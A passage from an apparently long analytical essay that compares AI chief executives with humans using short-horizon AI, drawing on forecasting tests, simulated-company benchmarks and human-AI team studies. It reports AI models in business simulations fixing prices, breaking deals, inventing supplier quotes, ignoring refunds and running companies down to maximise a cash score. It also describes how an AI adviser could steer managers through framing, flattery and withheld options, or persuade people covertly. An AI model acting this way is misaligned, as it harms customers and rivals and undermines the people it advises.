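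Any test on past events risks leaking the outcomes to the forecaster. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that combines several AI forecasts based on web searches, points out that testing on future events means waiting for them. On two completed ForecastBench rounds, the system scored 0.108 and the median superforecast 0.111. But 1.65 percent of its search results contained leaked information, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, an overview of 11 analyses. The two scores differ by only 0.003, so a few leaks could have determined which was better.

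Nobody has yet scored capable AI systems on real forecasts made years in advance, because the systems haven't existed long enough. They will still readily answer such questions. Alexander asked two of them for the probability that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. Their answers were 7 percent and 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10 percent. We can't tell from this agreement whether the estimates are right.

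Success on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) suggests that forecasters learn habits from short-range questions that mislead them on long-range ones, such as assuming that things will change slowly. Metaculus builds this habit into its own bots by telling them that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That is usually sensible for a three-month forecast but may not be for a 20-year one.

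Even short-range forecasts can fail when change is fast, as it has been in AI. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one in September.

### Forecasts made decades ahead

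There is some evidence on how well people make long-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* found that old predictions are often too vague to score, but Philip Tetlock collected numerical ones in 1988 and 1997. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored them against events up to 2022.

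The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would change or regions would break away. The experts specialized in the topic, and the other forecasters were well-educated generalists. The table compares their Brier scores with those of a rule that gave every country the average rate of change for the period.

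| Topic and distance | Average rate | Generalists | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On nuclear weapons, the experts' lead over the generalists grew from 0.01 at five years to 0.03 at ten, and was still 0.03 at 25. On borders, expertise didn't help over any time horizon. Both groups beat the average-rate rule on both topics at 10 and 25 years, even though the rule used the actual rates, which nobody could have known in advance.

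These results count against a simple version of Barak and Edelman's curve, in which a sophisticated forecaster soon does no better than a long-run average. The topic mattered at least as much as how far ahead the forecasts looked. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and a company's market can change much faster than a national border. The study was also small. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only 15 in total were nuclear experts.

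One rare event could have reversed the ranking. The nuclear experts thought nuclear war less likely than the generalists did, and scored better because none happened. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 on that question and the generalists 0.73, where lower scores are better. A good average record therefore gives limited assurance to a leader whose plans depend on avoiding a disaster.

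The nuclear experts may have succeeded with fairly simple reasoning. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that answering a few questions could reproduce their forecasts, such as whether a country had an active weapons program and whether it felt its existence was threatened. It took expertise to know which questions mattered, but an outsider could follow the answers. If long-range insight usually works this way, an AI adviser could explain it to a human leader, and an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a human with such an adviser.

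### Hurricanes

Weather forecasters can test predictions at many lead times within a single season. Three-day forecasts from Google DeepMind's hurricane model are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026).

Its lead also seems to grow at first as forecasts look further ahead. Michael Lowry, in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), compared its forecasts with the US National Hurricane Center's official ones for the season through September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30 percent at five days. The lead must eventually shrink, because weather forecasts become no better than chance at about 15 days, but five-day forecasts are too short to show when it starts to shrink. Even if a model makes useful forecasts further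 ahead, that doesn't mean the 15-day limit has moved.

Human forecasters show a similar effect for political events. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in the Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. As with weather, better forecasters can have their largest advantage some way into the future, at ranges where weaker forecasters have already failed.

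The hurricane result is also some evidence against parity, because it shows that experts given an excellent tool won't necessarily do as well as the tool alone. The center's forecasters have used AI models since June 2025 and rank DeepMind's among their best tools, so the official forecast is the work of people with AI. It did worse than the AI alone on storm paths and about as well on storm strength. The comparison covers only part of one season.

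### From forecasts to decisions

A strategist comparing options needs a conditional forecast, such as the chance that profits will rise if the company buys a rival. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that, around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions.

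Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead about cause and effect. For example, companies that buy rivals may earn more afterward because strong companies make more purchases, not because the purchases helped. To measure the effect of a decision, the institute is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one decision, and replay it many times.

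Forecasting tournaments also supply the questions. A manager who asks whether to open a factory in Poland or Mexico may get two excellent forecasts and never consider licensing the design to another manufacturer. Toby Shevlane, cofounder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some AI systems now pose their own questions. This could help people find options, but tournaments don't score whether a question was worth asking.

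People can accept the same probabilities and still disagree about what to aim for. If a merger has a 60 percent chance of doubling profits and a 10 percent chance of bankrupting the company, the owners and the employees may reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead.

Finally, competitors, unlike hurricanes, change course in response to predictions. If a company cuts its prices because an AI predicts that a rival will enter the market, the rival may stay out, and the forecast will look wrong even though it led to a good decision. The rival may also have an AI that predicted the price cut. Success then depends on how well each side responds to the other over many rounds, which a forecasting contest doesn't measure.

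## Simulated companies run by AI

Simulated companies test how well a strategist responds to customers and rivals over many rounds. An AI model makes the decisions, and a computer program that models the market works out the consequences. Researchers can therefore score a strategy without waiting years for it to play out. These simulations come closer than any other controlled experiment to the AI chief executive in Barak and Edelman's thought experiment.

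### Eight firms in one market

*CEO ARENA* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) put eight firms in a single market for 500 simulated days. The best performer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is newer than the models in the other experiments below.

Each firm starts with $500,000 in cash and the same small stock of goods. Once a week, its AI can change prices, stock orders, and budgets for advertising and research. It sees its own accounts and public prices, but not its rivals' accounts. The chance that a customer chooses a particular offer is

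exp(v) / [exp(v₀) + Σ exp(vₖ)]

Here v is the attractiveness of that offer, v₀ is the attractiveness of buying nothing, and the sum covers every available offer. Suppose two firms each have one offer at v = 1, and v₀ is 0. Each firm wins 42 percent of customers. If one firm improves its offer to v = 2, its share rises to 67 percent and the other's falls to 24 percent, even though the other changed nothing.

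Yan and colleagues compared eight AI models with "Rule", a fixed policy that uses no AI model. They had chosen Rule in a separate search across 75 simulated markets. A firm's score is its final cash plus the resale value of its stock, minus what it started with. To measure a model's effect on the other seven firms, they reran each market with Rule in that model's place.

| Chief executive | Average score (thousand dollars) | Bankrupt firms | Combined effect on rivals (thousand dollars) |
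|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 117 | 0% | +350 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98 | 0% | −221 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 8 | 0% | +134 |
| Rule | −47 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −115 | 4% | −98 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −120 | 0% | +109 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −159 | 13% | −518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −314 | 13% | −131 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | −435 | 38% | −180 |

Of the 216 firms, 145 lost money, but the two best models made a profit on average and beat Rule by a wide margin.

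GPT-5.6 Sol's firm did $132,000 better than it would have done under Rule, while the other seven together did $221,000 worse, much like the earlier example in which delegating helps one firm and hurts its rival. Sol spent heavily on marketing and took customers from its rivals. GPT-6 Astra's rivals did better than they would have done against Rule, apparently because they cut their spending by more than they lost in sales. So an AI chief executive doesn't always gain at other firms' expense. The effect on rivals also varied between markets, and Yan and colleagues ran only three sets of random events. They didn't measure what customers gained, so lower profits for the firms may not mean a loss for society.

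### A software company for 500 days

*CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) simulates a single company in more detail. An AI agent runs NovaMind, a fictional software firm that begins with $1 million and no customers. The agent has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements, starting research projects and negotiating with large customers. It can also write programs to analyze the company's records. The score is the cash left after 500 days, and the company goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero.

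NovaMind can sell to 26 groups of customers. Each customer has a budget and a minimum quality standard that rises with the price. Customers subscribe if the product seems good enough for what it costs, and they cancel at the next bill if it no longer does. The agent can't see these limits, so it has to infer them from sales, cancellations and complaints.

Many decisions also take weeks to show results. A research project costs money immediately but improves the product later, by an uncertain amount. Unhappy customers damage the company's reputation, which reduces the number of new customers. Competitors keep raising the quality that customers expect, and they copy part of any general improvement NovaMind makes. Improvements for one customer group are harder to copy.

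A good strategy may lose money for some time. In the best run by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, cash fell to about $626,000 by day 30 but ended at $12.6 million.

Chen and colleagues tested 16 models three times each. The table gives the best run for some of them.

| Chief executive | Final cash in best run | Bankrupt runs out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.76 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 |
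| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt on day 59 | 3 |

Only the first three models in the table finished any run with more than they started with. Of all 48 runs, 25 ended in bankruptcy. Best-of-three results make unreliable models look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs went bankrupt around day 190, and an owner who used it only once could not have chosen the good run.

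Claude Fable 5's result may partly reflect another model's work. When Chen and colleagues launched the test in June, they noted that one of Fable 5's three runs had stopped because the model refused a request. In the other two, some requests went to Claude Opus 4.8 after a refusal.

### The program that beat every model

The rule-based program makes hardly any decisions. It offers three subscription plans at $12, $25 and $55 and never changes the prices. It sells to one group of customers and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them, plus $200 a day on general improvements. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. It adjusts its support budget and computing capacity to the number of customers. If cash falls to $100,000, it stops all optional spending. It does no market research and ignores social media.

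The more successful models came closer to this policy. The program puts 97 percent of its development money into improvements for a particular group, compared with 88 percent for Claude Fable 5, 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, and 11 percent for Grok 4.20.

The program had two large advantages over the models, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems for Barak and Edelman's view that a simple rule does about as well as a sophisticated planner over long horizons. Chen and colleagues tried 24 versions of the program on the same random seed (the number that fixes the simulator's chance events) that the models faced, and kept the best. The program also advertised in the channel that worked best for its customers, which the models had to discover for themselves. In CEO Arena, where the researchers chose the fixed policy in separate markets, three models beat it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which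 had lost to the program in CEO-Bench.

The program's strategy was probably also far from the best possible. Chen and colleagues estimate that a company could finish with about $2.2 billion, roughly 140 times as much as the program did. The estimate is loose because it assumes that the company can win and keep customers in all 26 groups. But if even a small part of that is achievable, a better strategist could finish with much more money than the program, which would count against parity, at least in this simulated market.

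### Why the models failed

The weakest models misread the evidence. There were five places to advertise, so a company that chose at random would put 20 percent of its budget into the best one for a given group. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 put less than that into the best one. They also made much larger errors than the leading Claude models in forecasting the company's cash four weeks ahead.

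Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently. It cut spending early and then mostly waited, which kept the company in business but gave it no way to grow. Claude Fable 5 kept revising its plan until late in the run, and its notes to itself included plans for several possible futures.

The long horizon may not have been the main problem. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less cash than it started with. Investments may not pay off that quickly, so this doesn't prove that the models manage badly over short periods. But we can't treat the 500-day failures as a measure of long-range planning alone.

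The software around the model also made a large difference. Chen and colleagues used a simple system that cleared the conversation every simulated week and kept only the instructions and a file of the agent's own notes. When they ran Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in their developers' own coding tools instead, both agents took fewer actions per day and ended with less money, so a low score may reflect a poor setup.

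A high score doesn't always mean a healthy company. In its best run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420. Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers even earlier. The score counts only cash, so an agent can score well by letting the business run down before the end. Real owners would usually want a company that can keep earning.

### Price-fixing and broken promises

In Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs, an AI model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, starting with $500. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers may be dishonest, deliveries may fail, and a model's score is its average final balance over five runs.

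Scores have risen quickly. Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*. By August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record of $11,182, Inc. Russia reported. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000, more than five times that record.

Success in one simulated business doesn't guarantee success in another. Claude Fable 5, the best model in CEO-Bench, averaged only about $5,700 in the vending machine simulation, though at a setting that may have given it less time to reason.

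In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several models run neighboring machines and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50 to buy, then charged $2.14 after the others agreed. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six contests and broke 11 agreements. It also invented lower quotes to pressure suppliers, and in the single-machine test it ignored customers who were owed refunds.

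Other models have behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

The models knew they were in a simulation, so they might behave differently in a real business. If they behaved the same way, an owner who looked only at profits could mistake this conduct for good management. Price-fixing is illegal in many countries, and a real company might not face penalties for it until an investigation years later. Those penalties would add to F, the cost of an AI chief executive's failures in the earlier two-firm example.

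### Two finance professionals and eleven models

In a March 2026 experiment that included human participants, Han, Qian and colleagues simulated a company that lends money to consumers (*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*). The player acts as its finance chief for 132 months, starting with $15 million in cash. Each month, the player can close the accounts to get an accurate picture of the company, try to raise money, or do neither. Fundraising can fail, and any money raised takes one to six months to arrive, so the player has to start before the company needs it.

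A company that runs out of cash scores zero. One that survives scores

5R + C − 5,000N

where R is its revenue over the last 12 months, C is its final cash, and N is the number of times the player requested information.

Han and colleagues report that 16 percent of the AI runs survived, though the survival rates they list for the eleven models average 19 percent. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from good to bad. Two finance professionals survived every month and averaged $152.2 million. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B, survived four runs out of five and averaged $78.8 million.

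The professionals prepared for bad times by building a large cash reserve in the first 20 months, and they closed the accounts in 94 percent of months. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99 percent of months and never survived. A larger Qwen model requested many forecasts but never closed the accounts, and it delayed fundraising until the money had nearly run out.

The result comes from only two people, so it is weak evidence about finance professionals in general. The published averages and spreads imply that the two scored about $131 million and $173 million, and that one borrowed about $152 million while the other borrowed nothing. Two quite different strategies worked, which is some evidence that the simulation doesn't require one particular plan.

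The professionals may also have known the simulator. Two experts with the same years of experience as the professionals had checked its financial results for Han and colleagues, and they may well have been the same people. Knowing the simulator would have helped a great deal, for the same reason it helped the rule-based program in CEO-Bench.

The AI side of the comparison is also out of date. Han and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the only Anthropic model they tested was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The others were open models, some years old.

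Small samples also make it hard to rank the models. The larger Qwen model survived one of its five runs, while the smaller one survived four of five. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 20% of the time.

In an older comparison, from 2024, Hamza Mudassir and colleagues at the University of Cambridge had 344 people, including students and bank executives, run a simulated car company. OpenAI's GPT-4o beat even the best of them on most measures, but the simulated board fired GPT-4o sooner than the best people. It coped poorly with sudden shocks such as a pandemic. The models in Han and colleagues' experiment were also weakest when conditions suddenly got worse.

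### Weighing conflicting advice

A chief executive also has to choose between advisers who disagree. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (Dai, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 13 scenarios about seven fictional companies. The test is also called CEO-Bench, but it is unrelated to the Princeton one. The AI chief executive reads recommendations from the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, then decides how much money to move between parts of the business.

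In one scenario, a company had enough cash for about eight months. The marketing chief wanted to move 20 to 25 percent of the budget into a growing business, but the finance chief warned that a large shift could cause trouble with lenders. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved 21 percent and scored 54 out of 100, while GPT-OSS-20B moved 12 percent and scored 85.

In another scenario, the market for a business the company had been funding suddenly shrank by 35 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku moved only 3 percent of the budget and scored 35, while Qwen-Plus moved 22 percent and scored 88.

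The most common mistake was moving too little money, which happened in 21 of the 65 decisions. Dai and colleagues defined the acceptable strategies in advance, drawing partly on research that links bold shifts of capital to better company performance. The test therefore measures how well a model follows that view of good management, not whether bolder choices would have made the companies more successful. All five models were also small or old, each faced each scenario only once, and no people took the test for comparison.

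### What the simulators leave out

A simulated market can only contain the opportunities and problems its designers thought of. CEO-Bench represents a product only by its quality, so a chief executive can't invent a new kind of product. It also leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance. CEO Arena has no job market or regulation, and its firms can't talk to one another. Real chief executives spend much of their time on these matters and on persuading people who may refuse.

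A simple program has an easier task in CEO-Bench than in a real market. Fixed formulas produce the simulator's changes in tastes and the economy, so a designer can search for a policy that suits those formulas. In a real market, rivals could study a company that never changed its prices and find ways to exploit it. The rule-based program's success is therefore weak evidence that simple strategies would be enough outside the simulator.

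The time spans are also short compared with Barak and Edelman's. CEO-Bench and CEO Arena cover less than a year and a half. Han and colleagues' simulation covers 11 years, but the player has only a few actions to choose from each month.

Simulators might still help AI learn strategy. Developers can restart a simulated company as often as they like, unlike a real one, and Chen and colleagues hope their work will help train models to steer organizations. If those skills carried over to real companies, one of the main obstacles to long-horizon AI would shrink. Developers who want short-horizon AI would then have to avoid training it to maximize the cash a simulated company has left after 500 days.

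### The comparison nobody ran

None of these experiments tested parity by comparing a person using short-horizon AI with an AI working alone. CEO Arena and both tests called CEO-Bench had no human players. The two professionals in Han and colleagues' experiment used the same basic information tools as the models, without an AI adviser.

CEO-Bench could be used to compare people assisted by short-horizon AI with AI agents working alone. One group of people would run NovaMind with AI that analyzed its records and forecast the next four weeks, while the people chose the prices, customers and budgets. The AI agents would run it alone with the same tools. A third group, made up of people without AI, would show how much of any success in the first group came from the AI tools.

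The 500 days contain about 71 weekly decisions. If a person spent 20 minutes on each, a full run would take about 24 hours of work. Claude Fable 5's best run cost $265 in computing fees.

The test would need far more than three runs per group because luck affects the results so much. Suppose 60 percent of companies survived under one kind of management and 40 percent under the other. Researchers would need about 97 runs of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard for statistical significance. The runs managed by people with AI would take about 2,300 hours of human work, and those managed by AI alone would cost roughly $26,000 in computing fees if each cost as much as Claude Fable 5's best run.

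## Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have compared people using AI with AI alone in about 160 experiments, though on much shorter tasks than running a company. A team can perform very well while its human member only approves what the AI recommends, so good results don't ensure that people stay in charge.

### Chess teams

In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's leading chess player, played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both could consult a chess program during the games. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers. The León match ended 3–3. The programs caught both players' tactical mistakes, and Kasparov's advantage had depended largely on making fewer of them.

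An online chess tournament in 2005 accepted any combination of people and programs. Strong players with ordinary computers did better than the best programs playing alone, but two American amateurs running three computers won. Kasparov credited their skill at directing the programs to the positions that needed a closer look, which he considered more important than being good at chess.

People who teamed up with chess programs were useful because the programs still made mistakes that people could recognize. As the programs improved, those mistakes became rarer and harder to see, until the human added little or nothing. Correspondence chess players are still allowed to use programs, and nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

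A company's strategy is much further from perfect than a modern chess program's play, so a person may have more to correct. But the chess teams show that people who get good results with AI may not keep getting them once the AI improves.

### What 106 experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after the AI gave its input.

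They expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores, divided by the standard deviation. A positive g means the team did better. The last column of the table converts g into the chance that a randomly chosen team result would beat a randomly chosen result from the comparison group, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Comparison | g | Chance that the team does better |
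|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 67% |
| Team against the better of person or AI | −0.23 | 44% |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | 42% |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | 55% |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 63% |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | 35% |

AI helped people, but on average a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The gain on content-creation tasks could have been due to chance, because only 34 of the 370 results concerned such tasks. But the difference between content-creation and decision-making tasks was statistically significant.

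The last row matters most for parity. Parity requires only that the team do as well as the AI, so a failure to beat both the person and the AI would not refute it. But when the AI was better than the person, adding the person made the result worse by about half a standard deviation.

Barak and Edelman's arrangement leaves decisions to people, and the losses in these experiments occurred in decision tasks. However, most of these decisions were choices from a fixed list, such as whether a review was fake, and most had a correct answer. They are a poor model for choosing between entering a new market and improving an old product.

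### When overruling the AI helps

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The same procedure gave opposite results on two tasks.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To see how this can happen, suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The person corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly overrules a share *w* of its right answers. The team is then right in a share of cases equal to

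a + (1 − a)c − aw

With the birds, the AI was wrong in 27 percent of cases and people raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 63 percent of its mistakes. With the reviews, they lowered accuracy by 4 points, so they must have changed at least 5 percent of its right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

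The formula also explains why the chess teams lost their advantage. A person improves on the AI only if c/w is greater than a/(1 − a). If the AI is right 73 percent of the time, the person has to be more than 2.7 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If it is right 99 percent of the time, the person has to be more than 99 times as likely. Someone who overruled 2 percent of its right answers would then do worse than the AI even if they caught every mistake.

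This calculation counts all mistakes equally, which a company or a government wouldn't do. Suppose an AI makes 100 decisions and gets one wrong, causing a loss of 50. A person who catches such a mistake half the time, but also spoils two good decisions at a loss of 1 each, makes the team less accurate but reduces the expected loss from 50 to 27. Experiments that report only accuracy can't show this benefit.

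An AI could make it easier for people to overrule it by showing how confident it is. In the 2024 analysis, however, displaying the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference to the team's performance, perhaps partly because the confidence is often wrong. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a test in which Google's Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterward estimated that it had identified about 14. That version of Gemini is now old, but a manager who relies on any adviser's confidence needs to know whether its past confidence matched its results.

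### Experiments with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis could only classify or predict. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators. They had AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers, and they plan to keep updating the results. By October 26, 2026, the agents had gathered 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis.

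The pattern was much the same with generative AI. People using it did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The second comparison requires measuring the AI alone, which only 54 experiments did. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight outliers, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained statistically significant.

Both analyses probably exaggerate the loss a little. If a person and an AI are equally good, whichever happens to score higher in an experiment becomes the benchmark, so chance makes the benchmark too high. However, the 2026 analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models. If people have become worse at improving on AI as it has advanced, the average could understate their current disadvantage.

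The 2026 analysis contains one encouraging result for Barak and Edelman. Teams did better, relative both to people alone and to the stronger member, when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The 2024 analysis had found only three such experiments, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily have been due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the newer result as something to test in further experiments, because studies that divided the work may also have differed from the others in other ways.

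Researchers can also test whether AI tools help people more as the AI improves. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot in which participants tried to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. METR randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

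The pilot supports part of the case for parity, since people benefited from having a stronger AI instead of being held back by their own pace. But the speed-up compares two kinds of human-AI team, so we can't tell from it whether the people were improving on Fable 5's work or getting in its way. Adding a group in which Fable 5 worked alone would settle that. This is now practical, because OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents can finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

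The task was also a short-horizon one, since participants could see within the session whether the script ran faster.

### AI advice for small businesses

Randomized trials with business owners come closer to strategic decisions, though they last months, not years. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in Kenya with 640 owners of small businesses, such as food sellers and car washes. From May to November 2023, half of them could ask a GPT-4-based assistant for advice on WhatsApp. The researchers then compared the two groups' revenues and profits.

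The AI assistant had no detectable effect on average. Profits rose just over 15 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing well and fell about 8 percent for those whose businesses had been doing poorly. Profits of 100 and 50 would then become 115 and 46, so the stronger business would go from earning twice as much as the weaker one to earning two and a half times as much.

The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. The difference came from which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. For example, a struggling owner might follow a general tip to cut prices when the business can't afford it.

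Edelman suggested that short-horizon AI might give existing chief executives whatever they would gain from being smarter. The Kenyan trial is some evidence against this, because AI advice made good judgment more valuable instead of replacing it. Parity may therefore hold only for the best human leaders. But four out of five participants had never used generative AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, and the trial used GPT-4, which is far behind current models. Better advice would leave owners with fewer bad suggestions to reject. The trial also didn't include any businesses run by AI alone, which might have done much worse than either group.

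### Executives forecasting a share price

In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed nearly 300 managers and executives recent share prices for the chipmaker Nvidia and asked them to forecast the price in one month. Half then discussed the question in small groups, while the others consulted ChatGPT and, Dataconomy (2025) reports, were told not to talk to their peers. Everyone then submitted a revised forecast.

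Participants who had used ChatGPT became more optimistic and confident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who had talked to colleagues became more cautious, and their forecasts improved. Parra-Moyano et al. thought ChatGPT's authoritative tone and detailed answers had probably made people too confident in what they read.

The optimism may also have come from the forecasts themselves. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models' forecasts extended recent trends in share prices, although returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were too optimistic overall, and their ranges were too narrow. An executive who repeated such a forecast would look overconfident even without being swayed by its tone.

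The accuracy finding is weaker than a sample of 300 would suggest, because all the participants were forecasting the same price. If Nvidia's shares had jumped that month, the more optimistic group might have been more accurate. The rise in confidence is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on what the price did. It is also more worrying for human control, because someone who feels sure of an AI's answer has little reason to check it.

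The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from consulting ChatGPT and how much from not consulting colleagues. A group that did both would have helped, because real executives can ask an AI and then argue about its answer in a board meeting.

### How an adviser can steer a choice

Even if people and AI perform well together, the person may not be the one deciding. An adviser can influence a choice without saying anything false.

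An adviser can influence a manager's decision through framing. It can describe the same restructuring plan as saving 300 of a factory's 500 jobs or as eliminating 200 of them. Both descriptions are accurate, but the manager may find the plan more acceptable in the first form. Flattery can also influence the decision. If the adviser praises a manager's early idea and develops it into a detailed proposal, the manager may come to see the plan as their own and stop looking for its faults.

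Limiting an AI adviser to short-term goals would not prevent it from flattering people. If developers reward it for high ratings after each conversation, agreeing with the user can be an easy way to earn them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

Leaving options out can be the adviser's most powerful method. Suppose a company has eight possible strategies, and the adviser presents three. The manager compares them carefully and picks the one they like best. If the adviser knows the manager's preferences, it can get any of the manager's top six strategies chosen by presenting it alongside two the manager likes less, such as the sixth choice alongside the seventh and eighth. The manager chooses freely and reasonably each time, but the adviser determines the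 result. The adviser can thereby gain what the *Behavioural feasible set* paper calls real authority.

AI advice can also favor one kind of solution without anyone intending it. MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making* describes a study in which managers worked on a problem involving employees' behavior and working conditions. Those who used ChatGPT were more likely to propose solutions based on control rather than centered on people. The article argues that a controlling style tends to reduce employees' engagement and trust.

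A shared leaning toward controlling solutions matters when many managers use the same model, whether or not those solutions would have worked worse. If a thousand firms each have a human chief executive who makes the final choice, but all of them consult that model, their decisions may shift together without any single manager noticing anything unusual.

### Persuasion in the open and in secret

Experiments on political opinion show how far AI can move people's views in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford compared AI with champion debaters and professional canvassers. Across nearly 20,000 conversations, AI moved people's views about 5 percentage points more than these experts did, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

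*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that, a month after people in Britain talked with GPT-4o about a political issue, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate change in their views remained. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent.

Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable persuasion outside experiments, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies could use these models. An experiment in November 2026 suggests why. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

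- One group used a chatbot for eight weeks that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally.
- Another used an ordinary chatbot.
- The remaining participants used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

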